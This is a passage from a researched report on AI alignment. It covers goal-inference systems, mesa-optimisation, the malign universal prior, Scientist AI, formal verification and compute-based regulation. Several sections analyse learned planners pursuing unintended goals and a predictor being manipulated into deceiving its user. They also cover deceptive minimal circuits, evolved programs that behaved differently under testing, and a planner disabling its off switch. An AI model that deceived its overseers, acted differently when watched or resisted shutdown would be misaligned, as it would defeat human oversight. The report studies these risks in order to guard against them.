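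In one test, a character in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door before collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the character wanted the blue gem, while a system that assumed good planning might conclude that the character wanted something else. Across ten such sequences, SIPS's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for an older method.

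In four test settings, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of cases after seeing three-quarters of each sequence. The older method did better in the simplest setting, with 92% against 67%, but much worse in the others, where it did not have time to work out good behaviour for every goal. When people controlled the character, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word puzzle, though only five people took part.

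SIPS had to choose from a list of three to 20 goals that the researchers supplied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can have infinitely many goals, many of them steps towards other goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a later paper on the same problem, describes a system that proposes possible goals as it watches and then filters them with Bayes' rule.

A deeper ambiguity would remain even with a longer list. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. An observer can't tell which from the moves without assuming something about how well the person plays. People's actions can also differ from what they would want on reflection. Someone who has tried for years to quit smoking may still buy cigarettes, and a system that learned only from the purchases would help them smoke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to support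 the goals people value most, even when people fail to act on those goals, but SIPS models only failures of planning.

A system that can infer someone's goal also won't necessarily help them achieve it. A swindler could use the same inference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that governments and armies will probably use it for surveillance. Designers still have to give the system a goal, such as "help this person get what they want at the least cost to them".

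### Turning wishes into formal goals

Some hybrids let people state their wishes in words and still use an explicit planner. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents one called CLIPS. Like SIPS, it infers a person's goal from their actions, but it also uses what they say as evidence. For each possible goal, a planner works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind. If the person in the kitchen asks for a bowl, and the model gives that request a probability of 30% if the goal is soup and 2% if it is tea, the probability of soup rises from 79% to 98%.

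In one problem, a player asks for "the red key" when there are several, and CLIPS picks the one on the way to the gem that the player seems to be heading for. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. When CLIPS isn't sure of the goal, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost to the person. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal. A perfect score was impossible because some problems did not contain enough information to identify the goal.

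| Method | Maze with keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same system, using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same system, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that can read images | 0.29 | Not tested |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested |

GPT-4V dates from 2023, so we can infer little from its result about current models, which might well do much better without an explicit planner. The comparison between words, actions and both together is more informative because only the evidence varies.

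Such a system can make mistakes for several reasons, including subtle errors in its model of the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant can go wrong by treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. If it has done nothing so far, it may infer that the person has a goal that needs no help, and so continue to do nothing. They prevented this by having CLIPS learn only from the person's actions.

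The list of goals can also be incomplete. CLIPS considers only the goals its designers listed, which are four gems in the maze and six to 12 tasks in the household. If the person wants something else, the system may become confident in a wrong answer. CLIPS cannot ask the person what they meant, though its designers list this ability as future work.

The language model's errors have limited effect in CLIPS because the model only weighs evidence about goals that people have already defined. Its errors would matter far more if it wrote the goal itself. Inaccurate translations did AlphaProof little harm because it could still train on them, but a planner given an inaccurate goal would pursue it.

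People can at least check a formal goal before the system acts on it. They could ask a second language model to translate the formula back into ordinary words, then compare the result with the original request. This would catch a wrong number or a misplaced "not", but is less likely to reveal an omission. The formula for the tenant's flat would translate back to "keep the room between 20 and 23 degrees", and the developer would probably approve it.

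## Could such a system acquire aims nobody wrote?

A developer can state a goal correctly and still get a system that pursues a different one. This differs from specification gaming, which exploits a mistake in the score. A search selects a program by what it does on the examples, and a program that does well on them may be pursuing another goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A program synthesiser is an optimiser that searches through programs, and one of those programs may be an optimiser too, which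 the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Nobody chose the mesa-optimiser's objective, even though the developer chose the synthesiser's, because it came with a program that happened to score well.

Their analogy is evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes. It produced humans, who make plans, but rarely in order to spread their genes. Some decide not to have children.

A program's scores can't show which objective it has. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same reward. Only a maze with a blue door and some other red object will distinguish them. Or suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A program that aims for light and one that aims for button presses will both press as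 often as they can. The timing of the reward is a clue, because it arrives with the light and not with the press, but a search that judges programs only by their behaviour doesn't use it.

A preference for short programs can make the wrong aim more likely. Suppose a language has 50 primitives, and "red" is one of them, while describing a door takes three. An agent that aims for red and an agent that aims for a door both fit every example, but the first is two primitives shorter, so the short-program prior makes it 50² = 2,500 times as probable. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one.

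### When a search would favour a planner

Noughts and crosses needs no planner, because a few fixed rules give perfect play. Planning becomes worthwhile when situations vary a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues show why with a simple model. A search has P bits of effort to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Finding a program that can do x bits of planning for itself costs f(x) bits. The search divides what is left among the N situations, so the total effort that goes into each one is

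(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and finding a program that does 10 bits of planning uses 500 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a program with fixed responses gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, and the planning program gets 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, the program with fixed responses gets 1 bit for each, and the planning program gets 10.5.

A search for short programs can favour a planner even when the situation never varies. The route through one maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to write down. A general method for solving mazes might take 40 primitives, or about 226 bits, so the search would select it even if that were the only maze used.

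A penalty on running time, by contrast, favours systems whose answers were worked out in advance. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that it could also favour planners with the wrong goal, since pursuing a convenient proxy takes less computation than working out what serves the real objective. A search that proceeds by small improvements, as evolutionary systems do, may never reach a planner if a partly formed one gives no advantage.

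These conditions apply very differently to the main kinds of explicit system.

| Method | What it chooses between | Could a candidate be a planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Program synthesis | Programs | Yes, if the language allows open-ended loops or something similar |
| Bayesian inference with a fixed form, as for the coin | Values of a few unknowns | No |
| Bayesian inference over programs | Programs | Yes |
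| Tree search with a fixed scoring function | Moves | No, though the whole system is a planner |

Deep Blue's designers built it to optimise an evaluation function they had written. It might have pursued that objective in ways they disliked, but it had no second objective. The worry about aims nobody wrote partly returns when the evaluation function is learned, as it is in Stockfish today. Hubinger and colleagues think that hand-coding the search reduces the pressure for a planner to arise elsewhere, but a learned objective may still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

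Readable code has an advantage here because whether a program is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. An engineer can look for a loop that compares plans, or use a language in which nobody can write such a loop. Hubinger and colleagues thought it desirable to choose systems by their internal workings, but out of reach in 2019 because people could not see clearly enough inside learned models.

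### Worlds inside short programs

Bayesian inference over every possible program is the ideal that Ray Solomonoff studied. As *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts, Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that its prior, often called the universal prior, may be "malign". The claim is surprising, because the ideal predictor has no goal and nobody trains it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument in detail. It concerns someone who relies on such a predictor for an important decision:

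1. The prior weights programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run.
2. Short programs can therefore contain whole worlds.
3. Given enough time, some of those worlds will produce beings that reason and have preferences.
4. Some of these beings will realise that a predictor elsewhere may be running their world as a hypothesis, and will work out which part of their world it reads as a prediction.
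5. They can predict the user's data accurately, so that their program keeps its weight, and then give a false prediction when the decision matters to them.
6. Their program is short enough, compared with honest programs that predict equally well, to have a substantial weight.
7. Beings with aims of their own will therefore partly control what the user believes.

Xu estimates the size of a world using Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers have written its rules in as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading off one cell, for a total of 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because nobody has found such a pattern.

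The honest programs are long because they have to specify where the data come from. A program that simulates our universe must still pick out one camera on one planet. The beings can work out where people use such predictors for important decisions, and this reasoning doesn't make their program any longer. Xu guesses that concentrating on users whose version of the prior favours them gains the beings a factor of a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits, and that concentrating on important decisions gains another factor of 1,000, or 10 bits.

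Xu also shows how the shortest program can take an unwanted detour through another language. The example is a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and have the computer run it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass them.

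### Where the argument might fail

The most detailed objection is that the beings would need too many bits to find their output, because nothing inside their world reveals what the program writes down for the predictor. Suppose the program has 80 output instructions with three options each. The beings then face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, and a correct guess takes about 127 bits, roughly the size of Xu's whole 16-byte world. They might also be unwilling to put much effort into something so unlikely to work. Christiano's answer, which Xu passes on, is that honest programs also need a complicated rule for finding the right output, so only the difference in bits matters. The beings could also send their message through many possible outputs at once. Both sides are guessing at the size of the difference.

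A similar objection is that the beings' program is not short enough, because a program that predicts correctly for years and then lies seems to need an extra instruction that an honest one does not. Xu replies that the program contains no such instruction, because the beings themselves decide to lie.

The beings may not have enough computing power to predict the user's data and know when to lie. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they would need to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using much less computation than it does. A reply to the post accepts that the beings must use a more efficient method than the predictor that contains them, but calls such gaps common, since people can nearly always solve the same problem with faster or slower methods. The beings would also have to decide that influencing a stranger's decision was worth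 the computation, which they could use for something else they value.

A different prior would remove the premise that running time carries no penalty, but the effect depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is one bit for every doubling of the running time, a world that runs for 10³⁰ steps is penalized only about 100 bits more than one that runs for a single step. A penalty of one bit per million steps would add 10²⁴ bits, which would rule out that world and also true explanations that take a long time to compute.

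Even if every premise is true of the ideal predictor, no one can build it. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) points out that any robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply. Wyeth had come to take the argument more seriously but still had many reservations. One reason for the change was that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't treat itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, an error someone might exploit.

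Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. A civilisation could run millions of simulations of a person about to make a pivotal decision. Anyone in that position, including the real person, might then conclude that they were probably in a simulation and change their predictions to suit whoever they thought was running it. If this is right, a neural network that reasoned about its situation could be manipulated in the same way, so the argument gives little reason to prefer one paradigm to another.

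### Can the smallest program be deceptive?

A Boolean circuit is made of simple logical switches, each of which works once. A short program can repeat an instruction a billion times, but a circuit needs new switches for every repetition. The smallest circuit for a task therefore has to limit computation as well as the length of its description. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that such a circuit could never be a mesa-optimiser. If so, a developer who searched for the smallest circuit could rule out hidden planners.

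Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that developers can't rely on this. It assumes that for some tasks the fastest solution is to learn a good strategy while doing the task, and that on at least one task this learning produces something deceptive. It then shows that the smallest circuit for some natural task is also deceptive. One reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for other properties too. The result shows how a small circuit could inherit deception, but not how the deception would arise.

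The discussion also produced a more concrete example, in which an opponent in a game chooses its training moves by simulating a scheming agent. The smallest circuit that wins in training may have to contain a copy of that agent to predict those moves. The agent favours strategies that win in training but lose badly once the opponent starts to play differently. The deception in this example comes from the task, and it remains unclear whether a search for small circuits could produce deception by itself.

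### Scientist AI: a predictor that gains nothing from its answers

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that could predict what agents will do without being an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of the system's main component. That component is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, so the design combines an explicit probabilistic target with learned weights.

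Software first labels the data, recording measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not record the claim itself as a fact. The predictor then has to explain why people make a claim, instead of learning to repeat it.

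In the second stage, the predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given some context and the data. Another learned component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might account for the evidence. If a source makes a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, which gives people a chain of reasoning to inspect.

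Ordinary code then controls whether an answer is released. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of some specified harm, both if the answer is released and if no answer is given. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a set amount. A rise in p from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds.

Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail could itself cause customers to withdraw their money. If developers kept whichever predictor's forecasts came true, they might select one that caused bank failures. In Scientist AI, developers must train and choose between versions using only a fixed set of past data, though they can add later events to the data for a new training run.

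The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose released answers would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors with random initial weights into narrow bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines of algebra because the theorem assumes that a finite C exists. The hard part is showing that C × R is small.

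Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each mistake occurred in 1% of predictors, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure does. That makes it a poor guide to a neural network, which uses the same weights for every judgement. A single flaw, such as underestimating slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

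They argue that C is small because no training signal favours harmful consequences, though training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

The theorem also does not cover misuse by people, systems that use the predictor to act, interactions between several predictors, or errors caused by too little data or computation. The labelling stage is so far a list of requirements without a finished algorithm, and the paper reports no experiments.

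Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser could still be hidden in the network's weights. They argue that it would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or have to make a coordinated set of errors, which training penalises and which should be rare. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on the same unmeasured quantities.

Christiano's argument also applies to this design, because the prior they suggest favours short descriptions of how the world works. They answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, and that taking the possibility of such an agent seriously would raise the estimated risk of harm. This answer works if the predictor describes the agent as part of our world. But in Christiano's scenario the agents produce the predictions, including any prediction that an answer is harmless. The theorem offers no way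 to detect this, because the same posterior is used to judge which predictors are dangerous.

### Is there room for a planner in a few dozen symbols?

There is little evidence from working systems. Hubinger and colleagues relied on theory because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and because it was hard to tell whether a neural network was one. Two older systems without neural networks behaved in ways their designers had not intended. Charles Ofria's evolved programs behaved differently when they were being tested, and a rule in Eurisko raised its own worth rating by getting itself credited with other rules' ideas. But neither system compared plans against a goal of its own. Biological evolution produced planners with their own aims without using gradient descent, but those planners think with brains, which are themselves neural networks, and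 they took billions of years to appear.

Program length alone does not rule out a planner. Thirty symbols from a language of 50 carry about 169 bits, or 21 bytes, which is more than Xu's estimate for a world with intelligent life. The obstacle to such a world is running time, since AlexNot, for example, spends only 30 seconds on a puzzle. Ordinary planning needs far less time. If the language already has operations for making a move and scoring the result, a look-ahead search fits into a few lines. A short program could therefore plan a route through a maze, possibly to the wrong square. To deceive its developers, it would also need to represent them, their tests and what they would do if they discovered the deception, which is more than a few dozen simple symbols can encode.

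The limit disappears if a single symbol can stand for a complex operation. Naming one operation in a library of a million takes only 20 bits, and that operation might be a complete planner or a detailed model of human behaviour. A program with five calls could then plan against its users. A language model writing the code could also include a planner without any search having to discover one. An auditor would therefore have to examine everything a program can call, even if the program is short.

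## Could it be proved safe, and would regulators notice it?

An auditor may not have time to read everything a large program can call. The developer could instead try to prove that the program never does certain things. Formal verification means producing such a proof in a form a computer can check.

### What a proof about software establishes

Suppose a heater's control program receives a requested power and sends the heater either that number or 2,000 watts, whichever is smaller. The program passes on a request of 2,000 or less unchanged and replaces anything higher with 2,000. Those two cases cover every possible request, so the program never tells the heater to exceed 2,000 watts. Testing a million requests would give weaker evidence, because an untested one might still fail.

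The proof doesn't show that the heater is safe, since its wiring might melt at 1,500 watts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker cannot check whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have no obvious reason to understate what proofs can do.

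Language models make both kinds of mistake. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook method from the appendix of a well-known paper. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Engineers can avoid this mistake by proving things about the compiled program, which is the instructions the processor runs.

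A wrong theorem is harder to guard against. In another test, researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated it into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A theorem that a robot never injures anyone would be just as worthless if one of the theorem's assumptions implied that the robot never moves.

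### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs about software to cover its effects on the world. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Tan Zhi-Xuan. The paper compares testing AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4%.

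Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of things that the world model represents.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may do this with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure.

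One form of the resulting guarantee is

P(harm | M) ≤ δ

Here M is the world model and δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose δ by collective deliberation.

One example is a warehouse robot that must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model has three assumptions. People walk or run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. The robot moves at up to 1 metre a second and can stop within half a second. It has two sensors, each of which independently misses one approaching person in 10,000.

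In half a second, a person covers at most 1.5 metres and the robot at most 0.5, so they can't meet before the robot stops if it starts braking when the person is 2 metres away. The verifier proves that the control program brakes the robot whenever either sensor reports someone within that distance, and keeps it still until they leave. An accident then requires both sensors to miss the same person, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If people approach the robot 100,000 times a year, the yearly risk is at most 100,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.1%.

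This model covers every path people could walk at up to a certain speed, without predicting which one they will take. The proof has to work for all of those paths. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour in general, because a model that predicted people accurately would amount to a general AI.

A system can also satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike an open-ended reward. A robot that already meets its safety limit gains nothing from a wider margin, so it has less incentive to exploit loopholes.

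### When the model is wrong or nobody can define the harm

The 0.1% figure depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose dust covers both sensors in one of every ten cases where the first misses someone. Both would then miss one approach in 100,000, which could mean an accident every year. The proof would still be valid, because it showed only what follows from its assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for such errors. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per approach for the robot, the chance that the model stays right over a year of 100,000 approaches is at least 0.999999^100,000, or about 90.5%. The upper limit on the risk then rises from 0.1% to about 9.6%, nearly all of it from possible errors in the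 model. Over a million approaches, the minimum chance that the model stays right falls to about 37%. Engineers cannot measure the chance that they have overlooked something in the way they can measure how often a sensor fails.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this problem is far worse outside warehouses. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such a set, a verifier would need extremely accurate data about the starting conditions. Biology is the hardest case. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought modelling biology well enough would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

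Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. Finally, they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

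The last reply is correct, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's model might also be accurate but impossible for people to check.

Alan Turing's work on programs that run forever implies that no method can verify every possible program. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that nobody needs such a method, because developers can design their systems to be easy to verify. The restricted probabilistic language in which no program can inflate its score is a small example. But one of Dickson's commenters, a strong supporter of code that carries its own proof, found the proposals for the physical world "wildly unrealistic".

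Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, like SAT. No fast method can solve every case unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. Checking could still succeed on systems designed to be checked, since SAT solvers handle many enormous problems.

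Defining harm is difficult even with a perfect world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure of harm may work until a capable system starts to optimise for it.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by describing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly, but an engineer can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian. This is most useful where the harm is physical and easy to recognise, and much less useful for a system that advises a government.

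### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changes course

Safeguarded AI, the largest public test of these ideas, no longer has its original aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on it. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework, was the programme's first director. The 2024 plan was to use AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

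In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team for the next phase anyway, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

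ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for training into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. It also cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids, though it still hopes to work on them later. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

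ARIA presents the change as a response to fast progress, and the new work may well be more useful. But the programme now mainly verifies what AI systems produce, and has largely given up trying to make a proof of safety the condition for releasing a powerful AI.

### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

Cost used to be the main obstacle to verifying software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof shows that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification requires.

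Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would make such work far cheaper, because a proof checker rejects any nonsense they write.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced strong evidence for this in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes, and the project turned those tests into theorems.

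EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs, each of which calls a library in a particular way. The proofs show that each program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the theorem was true.

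A library can satisfy such a theorem and still give wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass, unless one of its internal checks caught the mistake. The proofs also don't cover other ways of calling the library or programs that run several tasks at once. The theorem about seL4 is much stronger, though it concerns a smaller piece of software. Comparing the two projects therefore makes the cost of the same job seem to have fallen further than it has.

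Even so, the change is very large. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4. It also reports that Claude proved something closer to full correctness for one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib, which Claude checked against the published standard.

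Others are extending the method to more common hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor type in most desktop computers.

Proving some parts of a system correct can still leave bugs in others. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a cryptographic system whose core components a team had set out to verify in Lean. The proofs established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

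### Cheap proofs for code, narrow ones for networks

Proofs about neural networks have not become easy in the same way. A proof has to consider two cases for each neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, so 300 of these neurons can produce as many combinations as a SAT problem with 300 variables. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but a large language model has millions of neurons. It also has no exact specification, since nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

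Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. A certificate offers a possible way around this. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target every minute. The square of the gap then falls to a quarter of its previous value, whatever the starting temperature. The squared gap serves as a certificate because its steady fall towards zero proves that the room settles at its target. For a more complicated system, a second network can generate a candidate certificate and a checker can confirm that it always falls. This works for some control problems, but it requires a mathematical description of the system being controlled.

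Because properties of code are easier to prove than properties of neural networks, it makes sense to combine the two by having networks write a program and its proof, a small checker verify the proof, and only the program go into use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing networks with verified code in important parts of a system. The code could come from program synthesis or from tools that extract an algorithm from a trained network.

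Developers could also keep using a neural network but limit what it can do. In the warehouse, a neural network could steer the robot as long as verified code controlled the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows this because its guarantee covers what the system does, not how it decides. The ability to prove safety is therefore a reason to include explicit components, but only a weak reason to avoid neural networks entirely. A system without them would also lack the tools that have made proofs easier to produce.

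The properties that are easy to prove are not yet the ones that matter most for alignment. A factory planner might never crash or make a memory error and still disable its off switch. To prove that it would not, developers would have to define the switch and every way of interfering with it. They would also need a world model that predicted whether the planner's actions would cause such interference.

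### Thresholds that count operations

A proof could help regulators as well as developers. A regulator could run the proof checker without trusting the company or understanding the system's design, though it would also need to know that the proof applied to the system in use. But the regulator first has to know that the system exists and that the law covers it.

Current rules for the most powerful AI rely heavily on how much computation was used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers). California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before a model is finished, and because larger training runs have usually produced more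 capable neural networks. Nobody has shown that this relationship would hold in another paradigm.

A consumer graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 3,200 years to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the Californian one. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could learn on one such card, its training would fall far below both thresholds. Even a thousand cards running for a year would perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below both.

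Even a symbolic system that used enormous computing power might not count:

- The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, while a program search or SAT solver works mainly with whole numbers and logical comparisons. SB 53 counts whole-number operations too.
- Both thresholds count computation for training. A synthesiser that searches for a new program each time it gets a task may do nearly all its work afterwards.
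- SB 53 covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks. A system that learned from its own experiments might not qualify.

Regulators would more easily notice a hybrid built around a frontier language model, because the model's developer would already have duties under these laws. Those duties might not extend to another company that used the model to write a powerful program and then ran the program without the model.

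Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with bills in New York and Michigan and found that all three would make major developers publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they protect their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. If a low-compute developer fell outside the thresholds, it would have no such duty, and outsiders might learn about its system only after release.

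### Other triggers and proposals in Congress

The EU AI Act gives officials more options. Its general definition of AI includes systems based on logic and stored knowledge. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic risk, after considering its abilities, number of users and other factors. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by whether they produce language, images or video. A planner that only sent instructions to machines would fit those guidelines badly, though they are not binding.

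| Trigger | Example | Would it catch a capable system that used little computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act and SB 53 | No |
| Designation by officials | EU AI Act | Yes, if they notice the system and it counts as general-purpose |
| Sensitive use, such as choosing whom to hire | EU AI Act | Yes, but the rules apply only to that use |
| Developer's revenue | Extra duties in SB 53 for developers above $500 million | No, because it applies only to developers that also meet the compute test |

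Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. One pending bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. One difference from the state laws, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, is that a company would count as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. Roll Call reports that the heavier duties would begin at $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year.

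Revenue is a poor warning sign of a sudden advance. The draft would not cover a company with revenue of $40 million, however capable its system was. A company that grew from almost nothing to $600 million during 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core oversight provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. These provisions would be of little use against a low-compute system if the final law defined "frontier" by training compute alone.

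Whether federal law overrides state law matters for the same reason. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Under the act, a system that fell outside the federal definition might have escaped state rules as well.

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want independent verifiers to do much of the checking. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would adapt better. Verifiers could develop tests for a new paradigm without waiting for Congress, but the law would still have to cover the systems that need testing.

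### Tests that ignore how a system works

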